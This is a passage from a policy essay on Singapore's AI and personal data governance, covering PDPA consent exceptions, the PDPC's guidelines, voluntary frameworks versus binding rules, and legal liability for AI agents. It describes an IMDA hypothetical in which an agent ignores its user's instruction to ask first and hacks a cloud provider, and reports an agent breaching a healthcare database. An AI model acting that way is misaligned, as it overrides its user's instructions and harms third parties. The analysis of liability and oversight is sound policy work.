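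2. Guidance. The company's plans are firmer, and it gives the PDPC details of how data will move and who will use it. If the existing policies are silent or ambiguous, the PDPC can explain in writing how the PDPA applies. It can then publish the advice for others, with commercial secrets removed.
3. New policy. If there is a real gap, the PDPC and industry work on a policy to fill it.

A datathon, an event at which teams analyse shared data, shows what the guidance stage can involve. The process began with datasets in which codes replaced identifying details, so that the organisations could find the customers they had in common. The merged data was then anonymised further and used to create a synthetic dataset of artificial records. The teams worked on the synthetic data, so they never needed the real customers' records.

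GovInsider described the sandbox as having "looser rules". Yeong himself said that the PDPC gave advice and clarified its policies, and he mentioned no case of it suspending the Act for a company.

### Asking for consent, and when a company need not

One idea from these discussions was dynamic consent, which means asking people for permission when a company wants to use their data, instead of in a long form when they sign up. A pop-up might appear just before an app shares someone's location, or a dashboard might let customers choose what the company can share. The PDPC worked with Facebook and start-ups on designs. People can decide better when they can see what the data are for, although those who see frequent pop-ups may just get into the habit of pressing "yes". Dynamic consent also doesn't help with sensors in public places, which often have no screen for asking permission.

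For some uses the PDPA now has exceptions to consent. Yeong explained two of them in his 2021 slides:

- Business improvement lets a company use personal data to make its operations more efficient, develop or improve products, and understand its customers.
- Legitimate interests covers lawful interests of the company or part of the public, such as spotting unusual payments to prevent fraud or money laundering.

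The travel insurer could probably use the business improvement exception to train a model that recommends policies, and the legitimate interests exception for one that detects false claims. According to Yeong's 2024 article, a company that wants to reuse personal data for business improvement or research must first try to develop the model with anonymised data. The exceptions remove only the need for consent, so the insurer's other duties under the PDPA would still apply.

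Yeong said in 2019 that a committee led by the private sector had spent about four months working with the PDPC on a proposal for using data to develop products, improve operations and understand customers. The PDPC included the proposal in a public consultation that year, and the business improvement exception covers the same three purposes. This is good evidence for his claim that cooperation with industry can produce law. It also means that companies helped to draft an exception to a rule that protects their customers, and the support Yeong reported from the consultation came from industry.

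### Sharing data without giving it away

The Trusted Data Sharing Framework, another voluntary guide from 2019, was for companies that want to share data with each other. Yeong said it distilled what the agencies had learned from the sandbox and an IMDA programme on data collaboration. Partners first decide what they want from the arrangement, what the data are worth, and whether to share directly or through a service provider. They then check the law, with the help of template contracts and consent clauses. Next, they choose the technical method and safeguards. Finally, they agree on how to monitor the exchange and control later use of the data.

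Some companies will not share data even on these terms, because they fear losing a competitive advantage or breaking the law. In his 2022 slides, Yeong presented privacy-enhancing technologies as a way around this, since they let a company learn from data without seeing it. In federated learning, for example, each phone or company trains a model on its own data and shares only the model's updated parameters. Android keyboards use this to learn which word to suggest next.

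IMDA and the PDPC set up a separate sandbox for these technologies. A company registered in Singapore proposes a real use, such as counting the customers it shares with another firm or making more data available for AI. If IMDA selects the proposal, the company has six months to demonstrate a working trial, during which the PDPC answers questions about compliance. IMDA then reimburses up to half of the cost. Because the company pays first and bears at least half of the cost, it has a reason to propose something it wants to use.

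### The data guidelines of 2024 and 2026

On 1 March 2024 the PDPC issued its *Advisory Guidelines on use of Personal Data in AI* (2024), which explain how the PDPA applies to systems that make recommendations and decisions. According to Rajah & Tann's *PDPC Issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in AI*, they cover using personal data to train AI, what companies should tell consumers when asking for consent, outside developers' duties, and good practice. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Releases New Personal Data Guidelines for AI Systems* notes that they also set out criteria for using the exceptions and gives product recommendations as an example of business improvement.

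The part on outside developers fills a gap, because many companies buy their AI. The National Law Review explains that a developer that handles a client's data should label its training datasets and record where the data came from and how they changed. But the company that chooses to use the system is still mainly responsible for complying with the PDPA, so an insurer, for example, could not answer a complaint by blaming its supplier.

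The PDPC published its draft guidelines, *Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in AI* (2023), more than three months after Yeong left. In his August 2024 article, he endorsed the final guidelines as an example of extending existing regulation to AI and said they clarified how transparent companies should be.

The 2024 guidelines left out generative AI. Yeong addressed part of that subject in 2025 in *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, a personal guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum. He argued that a developer needs a legal basis to train a language model on personal data, but that what the finished model stores is no longer personal data. Training breaks text into pieces, so "Edward" may become "ed" and "ward", which also occur in "edit" and "forward". The model learns which pieces are likely to follow one another. Unlike a customer database, it has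 no record linking a particular Edward to his address.

He accepted that models can still reproduce facts that appeared often enough in their training data. ChatGPT could give the home address of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, without searching the web. Yeong wanted developers to remove personal data before training and wanted companies that deploy models to filter their output. His legal distinction is less convincing than this practical advice. If a model reliably produces a private person's address, that person loses the same privacy whether the software retrieved or predicted it. And if the numbers stored in the model are not personal data, the PDPA's duty to correct wrong data would presumably not apply to the model itself.

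The PDPC gave that danger more weight in the generative AI guidelines it issued on 20 July 2026. It warned that people might be able to reconstruct health records or children's data from a model, and that such data may be difficult to remove or correct (Chng, 2026, *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules*). A company that needs consent to train a generative model on a large scale must now state that purpose specifically. A general notice about "new product development" is not enough, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore AI-specific notification requirement* (2026). The company can choose how to tell people, for example in its app or on a web page.

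Chng called this a new rule. Baker McKenzie more exactly described the guidelines as advisory but interpreting binding duties. This kind of guidance is much stronger than the Model Framework because a company that ignores the PDPC's reading of the PDPA risks enforcement. On the same day, the government released purely voluntary advice that chatbot providers should publish a plain-language card about what their product can do and how it handles data. Google, Meta and the bank DBS were among those that promised to do so within twelve months.

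### Lawyers and language models

At SAL, Yeong has applied similar ideas to his own profession. In 2023 he told Asian Legal Business that lawyers should start using language models, because they would learn the models' limits only by using them. He warned them not to put confidential client information into prompts, since the provider might use it for training. He also expected trouble for junior lawyers, because clients who could get a non-disclosure agreement from a chatbot would expect more from a law firm, and firms would have to train juniors for harder work in much less time. He had taken part in research that used a model to check draft contracts against a trusted collection of documents, which he thought was a useful alternative to having the model write the contracts.

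By October 2025, a lawyer had cited a case that an AI tool had invented. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Use of Gen AI in legal practice must be balanced* (2025), Yeong called the incident a reminder that checking is "a matter of professional duty". He did not ask for a new rule, because the existing duty covered the mistake. He pointed lawyers to SAL's updated guide to writing prompts, which advises them to give the model enough context and good reference material.

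He also recommended specialist research tools built on verified legal databases, naming SAL's LawNet and several competitors. A month earlier, SAL had launched a new version of LawNet and GPT-Legal Q&A, which lets lawyers search for legal information by asking ordinary questions, according to GovInsider's *Singapore trials agentic AI for corporate compliance*. SAL therefore stood to benefit from the recommendation, though Yeong admitted that no amount of engineering could make the technology infallible.

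The Ministry of Law published a guide for the whole legal sector on 6 March 2026. Oh (2026), in *Singapore issues guidelines for lawyers on ethical generative AI use*, reported that the guide's three principles are professional ethics, confidentiality and transparency, and that they are not legislated. As in the Model Framework, how much human oversight is needed depends on the stakes. A lawyer must review and approve court submissions and legal advice before anyone uses them, while spot checks may be enough for meeting notes. Lawyers should tell clients when they have used generative AI substantially, and offer them the chance to opt out.

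The minister, Edwin Tong, said the government had not turned the guide into law because the technology was still evolving and it did not want to stifle innovation. Yeong had given KAS much the same reason six years earlier. This reason is easier to accept for lawyers than for most users of AI, because lawyers already owe binding duties to their clients and the courts, and an opponent or a judge can look up every case they cite. When an insurer uses a model to refuse a claim, the claimant usually has no one comparable to check the decision.

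## The case for binding AI rules and the evidence on each side

An insurer that ignores the Model Framework breaks no law, and a customer whom its AI wrongly refuses cannot demand that it follow the guidance. Gaps like this are the main reason critics want binding rules. Soon and Tan (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, made a detailed case for such rules at the Institute of Policy Studies, a think tank at the National University of Singapore. They wrote four months after Yeong left IMDA and criticised Singapore's frameworks as a whole, not Yeong in particular.

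### The careless company and the refused customer

Soon and Tan thought the frameworks covered the right principles, but objected that companies face no penalty for ignoring them. A bank that already tests its models gives up little by following the guidance, but a careless firm saves money by skipping it, so the guidance may have the least effect on the companies that need it most. Soon and Tan suggested legally requiring developers to take proper care and companies that deploy AI to assess its risks.

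Supporters of the Model Framework replied that companies benefit from following it. Remolina and Seah (2019), in *How to address the AI Governance discussion?*, argued that adopting it makes it easier for a company to show that it handles personal data accountably. They wrote the paper as a speech for the head of SMU's AI governance centre, which IMDA partly funded. This benefit gives a company a reason to adopt the framework if it expects a regulator to examine its records, but a careless company may not expect that.

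Like Yeong, the government answers that existing law binds careful and careless companies alike. In October 2025 Andre Low, an opposition MP, asked whether the government would seek legal powers over AI agents. MDDI (2025), the ministry responsible for digital policy, replied that broad laws such as the PDPA, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act already covered many AI risks. This approach works for harms that a law already forbids, but it does less about an insurer that never checks how its model treats older customers, because the insurer may break no rule until the model harms someone.

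The EU's AI Act imposes duties before that point. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) explains that the Act classes a use as high-risk if it seriously threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, as software that sorts job applications can. Suppliers of such systems will have to provide activity logs and ensure a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, whether or not anyone has complained. The Act also bans some uses outright, including systems that manipulate and deceive people. The EU's reasoning applies to soft law in general and was not a response to Singapore.

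Soon and Tan also objected that companies judge their own risks. The PDPC recommends more human involvement when the risk is higher but never defined the risk levels, so two insurers could rate the same claims model differently. The PDPC itself reconsidered calling a bank loan a lower-impact decision. Yeong replied that risk depends on context and that a sector's regulator can write a more exact rule. But when Soon and Tan wrote, only finance and the public sector had their own AI guidelines.

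Soon and Tan's last objection was that the PDPC suggests companies let people ask for a review but gives little detail on how this should work. They wanted Singapore to consider a legal right to challenge an AI decision and seek a remedy. The British and Australian frameworks they praised for stressing such challenges were also voluntary, so Singapore could meet part of this criticism with better guidance. But a customer whose insurer refuses to reconsider a decision would still need an enforceable right to challenge it.

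MPs have pressed the same point. In May 2026, opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the guidance on AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026). In July, Alex Yeo of the governing party quoted the government's promise to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". He asked which risks would justify regulation, and whether human oversight would become mandatory for automated decisions that materially affect people (MDDI, 2026).

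Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, were more sympathetic to Singapore. They thought laws that directly restrict AI were the hardest kind of regulation to get right. They also saw an advantage in voluntary guidance for a small country that imports much of its technology, because such guidance avoids conflict with the different rules of the United States, China and the EU. Singapore's government can also legislate quickly when it sees a need. But they doubted that voluntary compliance would keep companies accountable in the long run, and thought more enforceable rules could help.

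The government's ability to legislate quickly is a good reason to wait only if it finds out about problems in time. It needs to know what companies are doing to find out in time.

### What the uptake figures measure

More than 60 organisations gave feedback on ISAGO. The digital ministry, then called MCI, reported that interest in AI Verify grew from more than 40 companies in 2022 to over 50 by April 2023 (MCI, 2023). Close to 500 professionals have gained certification.

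These figures measure participation. A company can comment on a questionnaire and never use it, or express interest in a toolkit and never run a test. A certified employee may work for a firm that changes nothing. MCI came closer to measuring use when it named DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft as companies that had adopted the Model Framework. But a company can adopt only part of the framework, and these four examples don't show how many others adopted it.

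None of this shows whether the guidance reduced harm. A researcher could test that by measuring how often insurers refused valid claims before and after adopting the guidance, and comparing the change with that at similar insurers that did not adopt it. The PDPC's case study of Sompo reports better fraud detection, but that mostly benefits the insurer.

The companies in the official examples are also unrepresentative. Soon and Tan noted that the AI Verify pilot and the Compendium featured mainly large finance and technology firms, although Singapore had close to 600 AI start-ups. They wanted the government to consult more small firms before imposing stricter rules, since many might be unable to comply.

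A recent leak shows that AI use has spread beyond those firms. An employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026). The PDPC wrote the Model Framework for companies that deploy AI at scale, so it was unlikely to reach an employee acting on their own initiative. The PDPA's duty to protect personal data applies whether or not the employee used AI to write the script, which supports Yeong's reliance on existing law.

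Evidence for the EU's approach is no better so far. Its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so nobody can compare harm before and after them.

### Keeping up with the technology

Supporters of voluntary guidance say regulators can revise it faster than a law. Singapore has extended its guidance twice since 2020. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA finished the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI in May 2024. It has nine parts, including data, testing, security, incident reporting and labels that show where content came from. It recommends that developers disclose a standard set of facts about their models, and that they disclose more about models that could affect national security or society. It also raises the idea of no-fault insurance, which would compensate victims without a dispute over blame.

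In January 2026 IMDA added a framework for AI agents. It is for organisations that deploy agents they built or bought, and it keeps humans accountable for the agents' decisions, according to Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA sets guardrails for agentic AI with new framework*. According to MDDI's later summary, each organisation should assign oversight to specific people and choose controls that fit the system's risks and autonomy. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, advised companies to start with low-risk uses and to let people deal with a human if they prefer, The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reported.

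Allen and colleagues pointed out that the need for a separate document on generative AI somewhat undermines the PDPC's claim that the Model Framework suits any technology. They also discussed a comparison of generative AI governance in six jurisdictions. Only Singapore fully covered the assessment and reduction of toxic output, but it had significant gaps in five of 15 areas, including users' rights and control. The study compared documents, so it cannot show which jurisdiction protected people best.

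Binding rules have not always been slower:

| Measure | In effect | Binding? | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Yes | Services open to the public in China |
| Singapore's generative AI framework | May 2024 | No | Developers and users of generative AI |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | January 2026 | No | Organisations that deploy agents |
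| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Late 2027 | Yes | Listed uses, such as recruitment |

China published draft rules in April 2023 and had binding measures in force four months later, nine months before Singapore finished its voluntary text. China still took companies' views into account. Critics said the draft was too onerous because it required providers to ensure that training data and output were accurate. Under the final version, providers have to work towards greater accuracy in the data. They must also label AI-generated content and set up a way for users to complain. Chee describes later Chinese rules for AI companions, including compulsory breaks and time limits for minors.

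The EU's experience is better evidence for Yeong's caution. The Act passed in 2024 with duties for uses such as recruitment due to start in August 2026, but they will now start in late 2027. Colorado also passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, then repealed it and adopted a narrower one. According to Chee, observers saw this as a response to industry complaints and federal pressure. The repeal therefore shows that an early law may not last, but it does not show that the original was badly written.

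Singapore's guidance on agents came out almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties take effect. That is an advantage for companies that want help now, but unwilling companies can ignore the guidance, and will still be able to when the EU starts enforcing its own rules.

Singapore's ministers do not rule out binding rules. In September 2026 Teo compared AI with civil aviation, which she said has "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations". She said AI would need similar arrangements "in time to come", but that the safeguards needed more research and testing first, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). This is close to Yeong's argument from 2020. The comparison also implies that voluntary guidance is a step towards stricter rules, though Teo gave no date for them.

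### Who is responsible for an agent's actions

Whether Singapore can safely wait depends partly on how well existing law deals with harm from agents. IMDA gathered lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives to study this between March and May 2026, and published their discussions as *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). The three co-chairs were a law academic, a practising lawyer and Denise Wong, who had taken over Yeong's posts. The group included staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but no one listed came from a consumer organisation. The acknowledgements include Mark Fisher of SAL and the Asian Business Law Institute, but not Yeong. Members did not speak for their institutions.

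The group looked only at private law, such as contracts and negligence, and made no policy recommendations. A majority thought courts could deal with many cases by adapting existing judge-made common law. That supports Yeong, but the group also expected claimants to face serious practical difficulties.

One difficulty is the number of companies involved. One may supply the language model, another the software that lets it use a browser, and a third the finished agent. To prove which of them caused the harm, a claimant might need access to secret code, details of the training data and an expensive expert. Some members thought the courts could handle this as they handle other complicated disputes, while others thought AI agents made proof uniquely difficult.

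Contracts can leave consumers worse off. Each company in the chain can disclaim responsibility and pass the risk down until it reaches the user, who has little power to negotiate. Singapore limits some disclaimers by law, but members thought the country needed to study how far a company should be able to excuse itself by warning that an agent may behave unpredictably. Someone who is not a party to the contract generally cannot rely on its protections.

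### Alice's agent under two kinds of law

IMDA's group worked through a hypothetical case. Company Y sells an agent that operates a user's computer, and warns in its terms that the agent may do unexpected things for which the user remains responsible. A user, Alice, tells the agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action. One night she wants a place in a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document stored with cloud company Z, whose service is down for maintenance.

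The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may soon be full, so it hacks into Z's servers. Z suffers more downtime and loses money. The agent also accidentally makes other people's documents public, and some of those people become victims of identity theft.

Under negligence, Z and these other victims would first have to show that someone owed them a duty of care. The harm was foreseeable in a general sense, but Y had no close relationship with them, and a court may not want Y to owe a duty to the whole world. They would then have to show that someone was careless. The model's developer could have trained it better to obey instructions and refuse illegal acts, and Y could have tested for this and added approval controls. Alice had told the agent to ask first, and watching it constantly is a lot to expect of someone using a personal assistant.

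The victims would also have to prove that this carelessness caused their losses. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it understood Alice's instruction and set it aside, but such reasoning does not always accurately describe how a model reached its decision. A court might also find the losses too remote, because hacking is so abnormal for an assistant that books classes. The law usually requires only that a defendant could foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it happened, but the group thought foreseeability would still be a problem.

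The agent may have broken in even though everyone took reasonable care. Under negligence law, the victims would then bear their own losses.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove fault. In one version, they could claim from any member of a defined group, such as the model's developer, Y or a company that deployed the agent. The members would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. The law could also name one company to pay first. Companies would still have to argue about what went wrong inside the agent, but they can better afford to than victims can.

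Some members of the group feared that strict liability would expose companies to unlimited claims and keep them out of the market. They also worried that users would become less careful, and that a developer who had tested thoroughly would pay as much as one who had not. Others replied that even a careful developer had chosen to release a product it knew to be unpredictable. The group discussed compromises, including a cap on losses, strict liability only for certain high-risk uses, and legal presumptions that would make fault easier to prove.

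The EU's revised product liability rules impose a form of strict liability for damage from defects in AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Singapore's product liability law is much narrower and does not cover losses from AI. The group advised against extending it without further study.

### Is an agent "merely a tool"?

Yeong's description of AI as "merely a tool" fits the group's starting point that an AI agent is not a legal person, so only a human or a company can be liable. If an agent follows its user's instructions, a court can treat the act as the user's own.

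Singapore's courts dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, where a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led one firm's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The majority upheld the trades, and decided whether the seller had known of the mistake by looking at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, but it is much harder to apply to an agent that makes choices its programmer never considered, and Alice's agent did the opposite of what she had asked.

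Calling the agent a tool therefore explains why the agent itself cannot be liable, but it does not help a court decide whether Alice, Y or the model's developer is. Tin Pei Ling, an MP, argued in November 2026 that people can no longer treat agents as machines operated by humans, according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026). Her conclusion was still compatible with Yeong's, since she wanted agents to be identifiable and accountable as they act for people.

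Ministers have differed on how new the risks of AI agents are. In July 2026 Teo said the agents' errors and risks were "honestly not completely well understood", as Young (2026) reported in *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*. She also noted that existing risk frameworks mostly assumed a human was involved in decisions, according to Fintech News Singapore. In October Tan Kiat How called the risks "extensions of existing challenges". He said existing rules applied and the government was reviewing how to strengthen them.

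In June 2026, a month after IMDA's paper, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database. This was the first known case of AI hacking a government network, according to *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026). OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later. Alex Yam, a Singapore MP, asked whether developers had to report such incidents promptly. Tan Kiat How replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility but could not wait for others to warn it, and that the government would keep reviewing its reporting rules.

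Organisations can improve their own security, as he urged, but a victim who does not know about a breach cannot limit the damage or sue over it. This is one of the clearest arguments for a binding duty to report breaches. Such a duty would also be fairly easy to write, because its drafters would not need to know the best way to build an agent.

Singapore is working on ways to trace AI agents. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that the Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system to check an agent's identity and authority before a financial transaction and record what the agent did. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could be used to identify agents. Tin proposed a registry, and the government said it would assess whether a national one may eventually be needed. Z could use a registry to find out whose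 agent had broken in, but a court would still have to decide whether Alice, Y or the model's developer should pay.
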